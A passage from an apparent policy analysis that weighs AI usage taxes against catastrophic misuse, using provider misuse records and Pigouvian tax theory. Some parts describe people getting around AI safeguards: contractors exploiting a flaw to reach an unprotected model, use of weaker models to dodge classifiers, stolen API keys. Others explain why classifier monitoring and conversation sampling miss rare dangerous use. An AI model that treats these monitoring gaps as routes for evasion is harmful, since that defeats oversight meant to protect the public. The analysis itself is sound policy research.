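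Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, which is about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of all bans. The share of bans that were mistakes could be well above 0.4%, because more than 96% of the bans drew no appeal. Users who can open a new account in two minutes may not bother to appeal.

According to the same page, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, in the same six months. Even if each report had led to a separate ban, those bans would be about 0.13% of the total. More than four fifths of the reports came from hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded file with a list of known illegal images. This method works because the images have already been catalogued, and no equivalent list exists for plans of attacks that nobody has carried out.

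In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few of its contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that weapons work was unlikely and worries more about distillation, which means training a copycat model on another model's answers. There was no confirmed case of weapons misuse among the contractors, but some did break the rules, apparently for more ordinary reasons.

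These records support part of the objection's first premise. Bans number in the millions and known requests for poisons or biological weapons in the hundreds, while there are few or no confirmed projects to cause a catastrophe. These figures count different things and come from different companies, but no plausible correction for those differences would show that weapons-building is a common use of AI.

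### Flag rates and samples of ordinary conversations

A more systematic measure would be the share of everyday traffic that a provider's classifiers flag. A serious weakness of this measure is that it depends on what the provider chooses to flag.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote the rules for one of its biology classifiers and retrained it. The new version was still meant to flag harmful content and research that could serve harmful ends, but it would flag many fewer benign requests. The number of flags would therefore fall even if users kept asking the same questions.

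When dangerous requests are rare, a raw flag rate mostly measures false alarms. Suppose one exchange in a million is dangerous, and a classifier catches it but also flags one in 1,000 harmless exchanges. It would raise about 1,001 flags per million exchanges, roughly a thousand times the number of dangerous ones. If retraining cut the false flags to one in 10,000, the total would drop to about 101. Someone tracking the flag rate would see a 90% decline and might credit better behavior or stronger deterrence, though only the classifier had changed.

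Studies of real conversations avoid this problem by sampling from all conversations, but the samples are too small to measure events this rare reliably. In 2026, Anthropic gave three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR, summaries of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. If one conversation in a million is dangerous, a sample that size has only a 22% chance of including any. If it includes none, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still 12 per million, by the rule of three.

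Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a method that would probably hide a dangerous conversation. Claude reads each conversation, answers the researchers' questions about it and sorts the answers into clusters. To protect privacy, the system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. This safeguard is reasonable, but it removes rare conversations that are unlike the others.

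The samples also leave out likely places to find dangerous requests. None of them covered business customers or people who reach Claude through the API. The sample of programming sessions included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, which a careful criminal would presumably have declined to do.

The labels can also overstate more common kinds of misuse. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will report one, however trivial, and that its summaries sometimes make conversations sound worse than they are. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favor names that clearly describe harmful behavior. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags.

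According to the appendix, Anthropic withheld or removed clusters that covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations, depending on the study. These percentages measure how much Anthropic edited the data, not how often people misuse Claude. Some of the withheld or removed clusters described how users got around its safeguards, but Anthropic also reviewed clusters for privacy and quality, and it shared the great majority of those that described misuse.

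### Why a low count does not settle the share of harm

Anthropic's response to the contractor review shows that an estimate of risk can rise even when the number of known cases doesn't. In February 2026 the company had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It then discovered the gap, reviewed the transcripts and found no clear misuse. It still raised its rating for February from very low to low, reasoning that one failure of this kind made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

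The objection to usage taxes needs a claim about harm. Let d be the fraction of exchanges that are dangerous, H the average expected harm of a dangerous exchange, and h the average expected harm of all the others. The dangerous exchanges then account for this share of the total:

share of harm = dH ÷ (dH + (1 − d)h)

Suppose d is 0.5 per million, the rate in the contractor review after removing the tests. For the dangerous exchanges to account for half of the expected harm, each must be about 2 million times as harmful as an average exchange from everyone else. For them to account for 99%, the ratio must be about 200 million. If the ratio stays fixed, a lower prevalence reduces the dangerous group's share of harm. People who cite the rarity of dangerous requests as proof that risk is concentrated therefore also need to show that each request is harmful enough to make up for its rarity.

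Ratios of that size aren't absurd. A person who asks for a soup recipe has essentially no chance of deliberately causing a catastrophe, so h could be extremely small. This is the best reason to believe the first premise, and it rests on reasoning about what misuse requires, not on the usage records.

Some of the exchanges that nobody flagged may also be dangerous. Suppose a provider flags 0.5 dangerous exchanges per million but misses nine for each one it catches. If all ten are equally harmful, the flagged exchanges account for only a tenth of the harm. Their share would be even smaller if the people who escape notice are also the most competent, which seems likely. All the risk in this example would still come from just five exchanges per million, but the provider could trace only a small part of it from its records.

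The most severe risks may also depend on a few groups that make up a tiny share of any count. Mowshowitz reports Anthropic's estimate of the danger from new biological weapons made by well-resourced groups. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to build one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a finished weapon causes a disaster, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall estimate is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures imply for ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, particularly for accidents.

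If that picture is roughly right, ten groups among hundreds of millions of users could pose more danger than everyone who ever asked a chatbot about poison. A popular crime series might double the number of flagged requests and leave the danger almost unchanged. An eleventh group, as likely as the others to try to build a weapon, would raise the danger by a tenth but add almost nothing to the number of flagged requests. Anthropic's low and high estimates differ by a factor of 400, and all of that gap comes from uncertainty about whether a group would try, succeed and cause a disaster. Usage records might reveal some of the attempts, but they contain very little information about whether an attempt would succeed or cause a disaster.

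## How much AI usage serious misuse requires

People planning a catastrophe could be very rare and still pay a significant share of a usage tax if each used an enormous amount of AI. Ten such people among a million users would pay 0.001% of the tax if they used as much AI as everyone else, but about 9% if each ran automated agents day and night and used 10,000 times as much as an ordinary customer. A tax on volume therefore misses the worst misuse only if that misuse is both rare and small in volume.

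Documented cases allow a rough comparison. Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Mexico figures come from the research firm Gambit Security, as reported in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records*. The first of the two copying cases comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

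| Case | Recorded use of AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for orthopoxvirus research | About an hour | A complete draft; no known harm |
| Avian influenza research | Thousands of messages over several weeks | Help with planning, analysis and writing; no known harm |
| Phone surveillance platform in Mali | One subscriber; number of messages unpublished | A system covering about 25 million SIM cards |
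| Reported break-in at Mexican agencies | 1,088 prompts, leading to 5,317 commands | Reported theft of hundreds of millions of records |
| Data theft through a software provider | About 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work | Login credentials from more than 40 corporate networks |
| Dating apps with AI personas | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Conversations with at least 25,000 people |
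| Copying of Claude by three AI companies | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts | Training data for rival models |
| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 | Training data for rival models |

Under a per-token tax, these cases would rank very differently by amount owed than by danger. If every message or exchange used 5,000 tokens, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add a quarter of a cent to each. The influenza researcher would owe $12.50 for 5,000 messages, the dating apps $5,900 and Alibaba about $378,000. If the influenza work turned out to be part of a weapons program, it would be by far the most serious case, but the tax on it would still be among the smallest.

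The figure of 5,000 tokens is an assumption, and the true number must vary widely. A dating message may be a single line, though the model usually has to process the earlier conversation before writing it. A programming agent can use hundreds of thousands of tokens on one request.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

The table includes only detected cases, and none is a known catastrophe. Heavy use is easier to detect. Anthropic says that one prompt from a copying campaign may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations arriving through hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal the pattern. A person who drafts one document in an hour leaves no such pattern, so brief misuse is probably more common than the published cases suggest.

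The published cases have a different bias, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. An hour spent on orthopoxviruses is notable enough to write up, while small frauds, such as an hour spent on a fraudulent email, rarely appear in such a report. This selection may explain part of the contrast between brief biology cases and enormous fraud cases.

The counts are also minimums, because each company sees only its own share of a project. The dating apps used models from several providers for different jobs. A researcher in China building software for electronic warfare used Claude and also ran a separate model on an internal network. Because undetected cases aren't recorded and the counts for detected ones are incomplete, nobody can calculate how strongly usage volume correlates with severity. The cases show that some serious projects need little AI and others need a lot, but not how common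 each kind is.

### An hour and several weeks of biology

Orthopoxviruses include smallpox and mpox. One customer of a reseller's account used Claude Opus 5 to draft the entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The account as a whole exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days, which looks like heavy use, but the part that concerned Anthropic took an hour.

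A grant application is far from a weapon, since it is only a request for money to do experiments that may take years. This one was for research on how a virus can be weakened, and that knowledge could also help somebody strengthen one. The help was valuable mainly because it saved an expert's time.

The influenza researcher used far more AI and apparently got less from it. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical and had limited effect. The two projects were too different to compare directly, but they suggest that a high message count can indicate poor help. Someone confined to a weak model may need many more messages to make progress, and a tax per token would charge that person more than someone who got a better answer at once.

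Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the findings before publication, went further and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber may be right about some of them, but the published evidence supports only the narrower claim that work useful to a weapons program can take very little AI usage. It doesn't show how much a finished weapon would take.

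### OpenAI's estimate of weeks or months

In July 2025, OpenAI released an AI agent that could browse the web and carry out tasks. In the agent's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI expected that the main route to severe biological harm would be persistent probing for dangerous information, and that success would take weeks or months. This seems to contradict the idea that a few interactions matter most.

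OpenAI wrote that it expected making a biological weapon to require weeks or months of sustained interaction. Teran's article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, overstates this by saying that OpenAI and outside experts discovered it. The company's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before OpenAI's statement, acknowledges that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might make such weapons. It adds that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one.

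In one OpenAI experiment, an hour with a mid-2025 model did not turn novices into experts. People without specialist training took 60-minute tests on making two dangerous biological agents, one test with the model and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On questions about the first agent, average scores were 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On the second, they were 36.9% and 37.8%. Each group had 33 to 48 people, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a small one.

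That result is now dated. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this with confidence about its current models. A stronger model might shorten the weeks or months of work. It might also persuade people to attempt longer projects they would once have considered hopeless.

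Even if OpenAI's estimate still holds, weeks or months of work may not require much usage. Someone who sends 100 messages a day for 90 days sends 9,000. The dating apps sent that many in under an hour and a half. At a quarter of a cent per message, the tax for the three months would be $22.50.

Most of those 9,000 messages might also be routine. A person could spend weeks summarizing articles, fixing spreadsheets and rephrasing questions, and get uplift (ability they couldn't have gained from other tools) from only 20 answers. The tax on those 20 would be five cents. OpenAI's view is therefore compatible with the idea that a few interactions matter most, although nobody has published a count of the decisive messages in a real project.

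A project lasting a few months hardly changes a tax bill, but it gives a provider's classifier repeated chances to detect misuse. If each of 100 conversations had an independent 2% chance of alerting a reviewer, the chance of at least one alert would be about 87%. The conversations would not be independent, though, since a researcher whose first question looks innocent will probably ask others that look innocent too.

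### Software that outlasts the account

The potential harm from the surveillance platform in Mali bears almost no relation to the amount of AI usage involved. According to Anthropic, a single subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators and can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. The potential harm is serious, though not catastrophic in the sense of a mass-casualty attack. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented detentions and abductions of journalists and opposition figures by Malian security services.

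Anthropic hasn't published how many messages the consultant sent, but even a very busy programmer uses little AI compared with a large software company, and the usage ended when the work did. The platform runs locally installed models on the agency's own computers, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work on Claude but did not affect the finished system. Likewise, a token tax would have applied to the months of programming but not to the surveillance that followed, unless it also covered local models.

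A weapons group in northern Yemen worked in a similar way. It had three rocket and missile programs and assigned several copies of Claude to separate jobs, such as writing guidance software, doing research and checking code. The group test-fired one guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that did not rely on Claude.

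Other surveillance operations use AI every day but in ordinary amounts. One in China used AI to turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into government briefings that treated dissidents and minority groups as threats, an amount of use that a public relations office might well match.

### Break-ins with few prompts and many commands

The amount of AI used in a cyberattack is harder to estimate because the number of prompts is a poor measure of it. In the Mexican case, a lone hacker reportedly broke into nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The operation used fewer prompts than the influenza researcher's project. But each prompt led to about five commands, and an agent may reread a long record of its work before each command. If every command used 50,000 tokens, the total would be about 266 million tokens, and a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would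 be $133. If only the prompts were counted, at 5,000 tokens each, the tax would be $2.72.

SC Media reports that nearly 195 million taxpayer records and other files were stolen, but that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The alleged targets included Monterrey's water utility, according to Claims Journal (2026), so an operation of this size may come fairly close to critical infrastructure. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

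Several of the operations in Anthropic's own report look much more AI-intensive. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. A single French-speaking activist worked through 42 targets, got inside at least 14 of them and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. Another group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, kept agents searching for unknown software flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. Anthropic gives no token counts for any of these, but agents that run in parallel for hours or days must use a great deal. (Some of the attackers used stolen access keys, so somebody else paid.)

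Operations that used more AI did not reliably do more harm. Anthropic writes that autonomy increases an operation's scale and speed, but that severity depends on many other things. It adds that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. In a Russian espionage campaign, for example, a person made each targeting decision, and the attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency.

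For catastrophic misuse, the choice of target probably matters more than the number of targets. An extortion gang earns more by breaking into fifty companies than into one, so its AI usage and the damage it does tend to rise together. Someone who wants to cut off a region's electricity may need to break into only one well-chosen network. That could still take a huge amount of automated searching, but the amount can't be estimated from the published cases.

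### Fraud that grows with use and propaganda that doesn't

The dating apps come closest to a case where usage measures harm. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps and advertised the conversations as fully human, but AI personas outnumbered real people by about three to one. More than 4,700 personas were active in the two weeks Anthropic examined. There were about 94 messages for each of the 25,000 people, who had to pay to keep talking after using up an allowance. More victims or longer conversations meant more tokens, so a tax would at least have grown with the deception, although at $5,900 it would have cost about 24 cents per person.

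Other frauds need less AI usage. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, a Reuters report (Sophia, 2026), describes a scam that used ChatGPT to write advertisements and promotional text for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. It likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to OpenAI. One advertisement can attract many victims without using more tokens, and the scammers then pressed their targets to make large payments.

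In propaganda, the volume of text seems a poor guide to its effect. Investigators use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Few real readers responded, and Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China, one of which generated large batches of short comments. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response, and the company placed the activity in Category One.

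The most effective influence operation OpenAI has disrupted used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this Russian campaign in Latin America Category Five, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The operators ran a sham research center whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. In most cases OpenAI didn't see its models producing the campaign's public material. The operators may have written that material with other tools, so their total use of AI could be larger. Still, much of the campaign's influence seems to have come from its local staff and its respectable appearance, which token counts don't measure.

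### Copying a model takes millions of exchanges

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, involves by far the most usage of any serious misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this without permission. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, spread over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a busy customer.

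Later campaigns were larger. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, and its total from May to July 2026 was about nine times that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic also attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek.

It is less clear how dangerous this copying is. Copying takes valuable work from a competitor, a commercial harm that Anthropic has an obvious interest in stressing. Anthropic also argues that copying is a safety risk because a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. It says its own research found that a copy can gain abilities relevant to biology or cyberattacks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, the risk comes from millions of ordinary exchanges about programming and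 reasoning, each contributing a little, rather than from a few alarming questions.

A catastrophe would still require somebody to misuse the copied model, and that person might need only a few hundred messages. A tax on the original model would collect a lot from the company that made the copy and nothing from the copy's later user. Whether that company should count as a dangerous user depends on how likely such misuse is, which we can't infer from the number of exchanges.

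### Knowledge and repeated labor

How much usage each of these cases requires depends largely on what people want the AI for. Someone trying to make a biological weapon mostly needs knowledge and judgment from a model, because the physical work happens in a laboratory, and they need each correct answer only once. Someone running a conversational fraud needs labor, and more of it for every new victim. Copying a model takes a huge number of examples. Cyberattacks need both knowledge and labor, since an attacker can reuse a software flaw many times but still has to find the valuable data in each victim's network.

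If a tax persuaded the owners of the dating apps to halve their AI use, they would probably deceive fewer people or deceive them for less time. A would-be weapon maker who halved their AI use would presumably give up routine requests first, such as formatting and summaries, and keep the questions they could not answer in any other way, so the danger might hardly change.

Some biological work needs more AI, however. One researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to help build software that designs molecules based on animal venoms, with painkillers and antidepressants among the stated aims. The same software could also design harmful molecules. Searching through many candidates can take a lot of computing, but a specialized program can do this without a language model, so little of that computing might be billed in tokens.

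## How a uniform tax performs when harm differs between uses

A tax on AI usage reduces harm by getting people to give up some uses, so it could deter people planning a catastrophe even if they would pay almost none of it. These people may be few, and some of them need very little AI, but someone who would owe only a few cents might still give up much of their use.

Peter Diamond's *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (1973) derives the best rate for a uniform tax on users of congested facilities who cause one another different amounts of harm. The result applies equally well to a tax that charges every AI query the same amount.

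### Deriving the best uniform tax

Divide the users of an AI service into groups and call any one of them group i. The derivation needs five quantities:

- xᵢ is the number of queries that group i makes in a year.
- p is the price of a query before tax. For now, assume it equals the cost of running the query.
- t is the tax per query, which is the same for everyone.
- hᵢ is the marginal external harm of a query from group i.
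- |dxᵢ/dp| is group i's response to price, meaning how many fewer queries it makes for each small rise in the price. (The bars remove the minus sign.)

Now raise the tax very slightly. Some users drop a query that was only just worth what they paid for it. That query was worth p + t to its user and cost p to run, so dropping it is a net loss of t. Other people are better off by hᵢ, the harm they no longer face. The tax on all the remaining queries moves money from users to the government, which can return it, so it cancels out. Adding up the dropped queries gives the effect on total welfare, W:

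dW/dt = Σ (hᵢ − t) × |dxᵢ/dp|

Raising the tax is worthwhile until this sum falls to zero. Setting it to zero and solving for t gives Diamond's formula for the best uniform tax, t*:

t* = Σ hᵢ|dxᵢ/dp| ÷ Σ |dxᵢ/dp|

The best tax therefore equals the average of the groups' marginal harms, weighted by how many queries each group gives up when the price rises. A group that doesn't respond to the price has no weight, however dangerous it is. Struyven (2012), in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, explains this with a road toll. If the toll mainly reduces driving by people with clean cars, it is less useful and should be lower.

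### A trillion queries, ten thousand of them dangerous

Suppose people send AI services one trillion queries a year at 2 cents each. Ten thousand of these, or one in 100 million, are dangerous, and each dangerous query carries an expected harm of $1 million, for a total of $10 billion. The other queries harm nobody. Everyone has an elasticity of 0.5 at the current price, and demand is linear, so each additional cent of tax removes the same number of queries.

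A 1-cent tax raises the price by 50%, so people make 25% fewer queries. The number of dangerous queries falls by 2,500, which avoids $2.5 billion of expected harm. Harmless users give up about 250 billion queries. Some of those queries were barely worth 2 cents and others were worth almost 3, so the average loss is half a cent and the total loss is $1.25 billion. Society gains $1.25 billion on balance. (This leaves out what the misusers themselves lose, which at these prices would be about $12.50.)

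One cent is also the best uniform tax in this case. Since everyone responds equally to the tax, Diamond's formula reduces to the simple average of harm per query, which is $10 billion divided by a trillion queries.

The tax raises $7.5 billion, of which $75 comes from the remaining dangerous queries. Even with this extreme dilution, the tax does more good than harm.

The result changes completely if misusers respond only a tenth as much as everyone else.

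| | Misusers respond as much as others | Misusers respond a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided by a 1-cent tax | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| Loss to harmless users from a 1-cent tax | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Net effect of a 1-cent tax | $1.25 billion gain | $1 billion loss |
| Best uniform tax | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| Net gain from the best uniform tax | $1.25 billion | $12.5 million |

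A uniform tax fails if misusers respond weakly to it, but not merely because misuse is a small share of the tax base. The gain from the best tax is proportional to the square of misusers' response. If they respond a tenth as much, the best tax is a tenth as high and the gain is a hundredth as large. If misusers respond half as strongly as other people, the 1-cent tax breaks even.

The first column depends on the generous assumption that someone whose queries each carry $1 million of expected harm would give up a quarter of them to save one cent per query. The formula can't show whether real misusers respond anything like this much, so that has to be settled with evidence.

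The best tax depends on the expected harm multiplied by how strongly misusers respond to the tax. If the 10,000 queries carried $100 billion of expected harm instead of $10 billion, a 1-cent tax would again be best with the weak response, and it would again gain $1.25 billion. Two people who agree about how misusers behave could therefore still disagree about the tax if one thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the other does.

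### What concentration changes

If the same $10 billion were spread evenly, each of the trillion queries would carry 1 cent of expected harm. If everyone responds equally to the tax, the best rate is still 1 cent and the gain is still $1.25 billion, so concentrating the harm in a few queries doesn't change what the uniform tax achieves.

Whether harm is even or concentrated greatly affects how much another policy could improve on the uniform tax. When every use is equally harmful, no policy can do better, because users already pay for exactly the harm they cause. When the harm is concentrated in 10,000 dangerous queries, a $1 million charge on each, if anyone could identify them, would presumably stop them all and avoid the full $10 billion in harm at almost no cost to anyone else. The uniform tax gains an eighth of that amount if misusers respond like other people, and one eight-hundredth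 if they respond a tenth as much.

### Complications that lower the best tax

Diamond's formula uses the harm of the queries that people drop in response to the tax. If misusers gave up their routine requests first, they might cut their queries by 25% but the danger by only 2.5%, giving the same result as in the second column of the table. The tax would then fail even though a study that counted misusers' queries would find an ordinary response to price.

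The price of a query may also exceed the cost of running it. This markup already discourages use, so the best tax is lower by the same amount. With a markup of 0.5 cents, the best tax falls from 1 cent to 0.5 cents if misusers respond to price as much as other users do. If they respond a tenth as much, it falls from 0.1 cents to a subsidy of 0.4 cents. Benefits to third parties also lower the best tax. If each harmless query were worth 0.1 cents to someone other than the user, such as a colleague who receives a clearer report, the best tax with no markup and the weaker response would be zero. If a company sells queries below cost, the best tax is higher.

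Diamond also found that the best surcharge can be zero even when users harm one another. Struyven gives an example in which one driver cares mostly about price and another mostly about traffic. With a toll, the first drives less, and the second drives more because the road is emptier, which hurts the first. In that example, the two effects cancel out at a toll of zero. Struyven notes that the surcharge should generally be lower when the worst polluters care a lot about congestion and little about price. An AI service short of computing power could have the same problem on a small scale if harmless users left and the service became faster for everyone else.

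### Gasoline taxes and dirty cars

A gasoline tax charges the same amount for every gallon, although some cars pollute much more than others. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) measured how well such a tax corrects the damage cars do to local air. California requires many cars to pass regular smog checks, which record their odometer readings and exhaust emissions. Knittel and Sandler used about 120 million of these records to estimate how much less people drove each car as gasoline became more expensive. The price rose from roughly $1.35 to $3.20 a gallon during the period, which gave them plenty of variation to study.

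Owners of dirtier cars responded more to fuel costs. When the fuel cost of a mile rose by 10%, people drove the dirtiest quarter of cars (ranked by nitrogen oxides) about 2.9% less, the next quarter 1.6% less, and the third 0.6% less. They drove the cleanest quarter very slightly more. Part of the reason is that people with lower incomes tend to own dirtier cars and to be more sensitive to fuel prices. Households with two cars can also drive the newer one more when gasoline gets expensive. The dirtiest quarter also emitted about ten times as much per mile as the cleanest.

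This pattern is the opposite of what critics of usage taxes expect from AI misusers. It should make the tax work better, and under Diamond's formula it raises the best rate. In 1998 the average harm was 61 cents per gallon, but the best uniform tax was 86 cents because the gallons people gave up were dirtier than average.

Even at its best rate, the uniform tax eliminated only about 30% of the deadweight loss from local pollution between 1998 and 2008. Deadweight loss is the net loss from too much or too little of an activity. A tax set at the simple average of harm, ignoring differences in response, eliminated about 27%, so choosing the rate carefully added only three percentage points. The main problem was that a single rate was too high for more than 72% of cars and far too low for the most polluting ones. In the published version, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*,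 Knittel and Sandler (2018) likewise found that the best uniform taxes addressed less than a third of the loss.

Varying the tax by an observable trait helped much more, provided it was the right trait:

| Gasoline tax, at its best rates | Share of deadweight loss eliminated |
|---|---|
| One rate for all of California | 30% |
| A different rate for each county | 35% |
| A different rate for each age of car | 66% |
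| A different rate for each county and age | 73% |

A car's age is a good guide to its emissions and is already on the registration, but AI companies have no equally simple marker of a dangerous query. A uniform tax on cars would also work better without the worst polluters. Knittel and Sandler calculated that if the dirtiest 1% of cars left the road, the best uniform tax would eliminate 38% of the remaining loss. A similar approach for AI would block the most dangerous requests and tax the rest, although effective blocking might leave little misuse for the tax to reduce.

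Fullerton and West (2010) reached a more favorable conclusion about uniform taxes on cars. In *Control of Car Pollution*, they simulated uniform rates on gasoline, engine size and vehicle age, and found that some combinations performed quite well even though drivers and cars varied a lot. Knittel and Sandler's estimate for a gasoline tax alone is much lower than Fullerton and West's. It seems more reliable because it uses the measured emissions and mileage of individual cars, while Fullerton and West had to match data from a small inspection program to a survey of household spending. Both pairs of researchers agree that a tax works better when it uses more information about the car.

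### Alcohol taxes and heavy drinkers

Alcohol is closer to AI misuse in one respect, because a minority of drinkers causes most of the harm to others. In *Tax design in the alcohol market*, Griffith, O'Connell and Smith (2018) calculated the best alcohol taxes for Britain from records of the alcohol that 11,634 households brought home and scanned. They sorted the households into heavier and lighter drinkers by their 2010 purchases, and used 2011 purchases to estimate how each group responded to prices.

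For a single tax on ethanol (pure alcohol), they rewrite Diamond's formula in a form that separates harm from response:

t* = average marginal harm + (covariance of harm and response ÷ average response)

The covariance is positive when people who do more harm also respond more to price, and negative when they respond less. It was positive in California, where drivers of dirtier cars responded more to price. In the trillion-query example where misusers don't respond to price, the average harm is 1 cent and the second term is minus 0.9 cents, so the best tax is 0.1 cents.

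Heavy drinkers bought stronger and cheaper drinks than light drinkers did. When prices changed, heavy drinkers were much more willing to switch drinks but less willing to give up alcohol altogether. A higher tax rate on strong spirits could therefore move them toward weaker drinks without raising the price of beer.

Griffith and colleagues estimate that replacing Britain's existing alcohol taxes with the best single tax on ethanol would be worth about £1.2 billion. Varying the rate by type and strength of drink would add about £400 million if the 18% of households that buy the most ethanol cause 95% of the harm. Varied rates are worth more when the heaviest drinkers cause a larger share of the harm. The 95% is an assumption, because the purchase records show who buys the alcohol but not who gets into fights or crashes cars. Griffith and colleagues therefore tried several assumptions about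 how quickly harm rises with drinking.

The £1.2 billion gain is good evidence that a uniform rate can be useful when harm is concentrated. But that gain is relative to a badly designed system that taxes wine and cider by the liter instead of by alcohol content, not relative to leaving alcohol untaxed.

Alcohol taxes also have a big advantage that token taxes may lack, because the people who do the most harm buy the most alcohol. Griffith and colleagues cite American figures in which frequent binge drinkers are 7% of the population and drink 45% of the alcohol that adults consume. They automatically pay more ethanol tax than someone who has a glass of wine on Sundays. A token tax could easily charge a weapons researcher less than it charges a student with a long reading list.

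Heavy drinkers switch drinks, and AI misusers might similarly switch models rather than give up AI. If so, a uniform tax on all models would do little, while a higher rate on the most capable ones might push some misusers toward weaker ones. This would work only if the weaker models were much less useful for causing harm and the price difference were large enough for a misuser to care.

### How closely the taxed quantity has to fit the harm

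A government can rarely tax harm itself, so it taxes something that it hopes will rise and fall with the harm. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) give a simple way to measure how well the substitute tracks harm. They fit a straight line to the harm from each product, plotted against the quantity the government taxes, and calculate R², the share of the variation in harm that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means that the taxed quantity is no guide to harm.

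Under certain conditions, R² also equals the share of the possible improvement over a flat tax that the government can get by taxing the substitute. This is because a tax that is wrong by an amount e causes a loss of roughly ½ × (response to price) × e², so a tax that is 2 cents too high causes four times the loss of one that is 1 cent too high. Minimizing the total loss therefore means minimizing the sum of squared errors, which is how statisticians fit a line.

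In the 2018 working paper, Jacobsen and colleagues apply this to American fuel economy rules, which work like a tax on cars that use more gasoline per mile. The rules ignore how far each model is driven before it is scrapped. Fuel economy predicts a model's lifetime carbon dioxide emissions poorly, with an R² of 0.29, so the rules capture only about 29% of the improvement that taxing lifetime emissions would bring. But an imprecise measure can also work very well, and the paper finds that rules based on an older laboratory test of fuel economy still captured more than 95% of the possible gain despite the test's errors.

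R² measures how much a tax improves on a flat tax at the average rate. A flat tax per query therefore has an R² of 0 by definition, even though it gains $1.25 billion over no tax in the first column of the trillion-query table. A tax per token charges long queries more than short ones, so it improves on a tax per query only if long queries tend to be more dangerous, and the improvement is small unless that link is fairly strong. If the correlation between tokens and harm were 0.1, R² would be 0.01, and the token tax would capture 1% of the possible improvement over a flat tax.

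R² is accurate only if the size of the error in the tax is unrelated to how strongly people respond to the tax. That condition fails if misusers barely respond. To correct for this, Jacobsen and colleagues propose weighting each product by its response before fitting the line, much as Diamond's formula weights by response.

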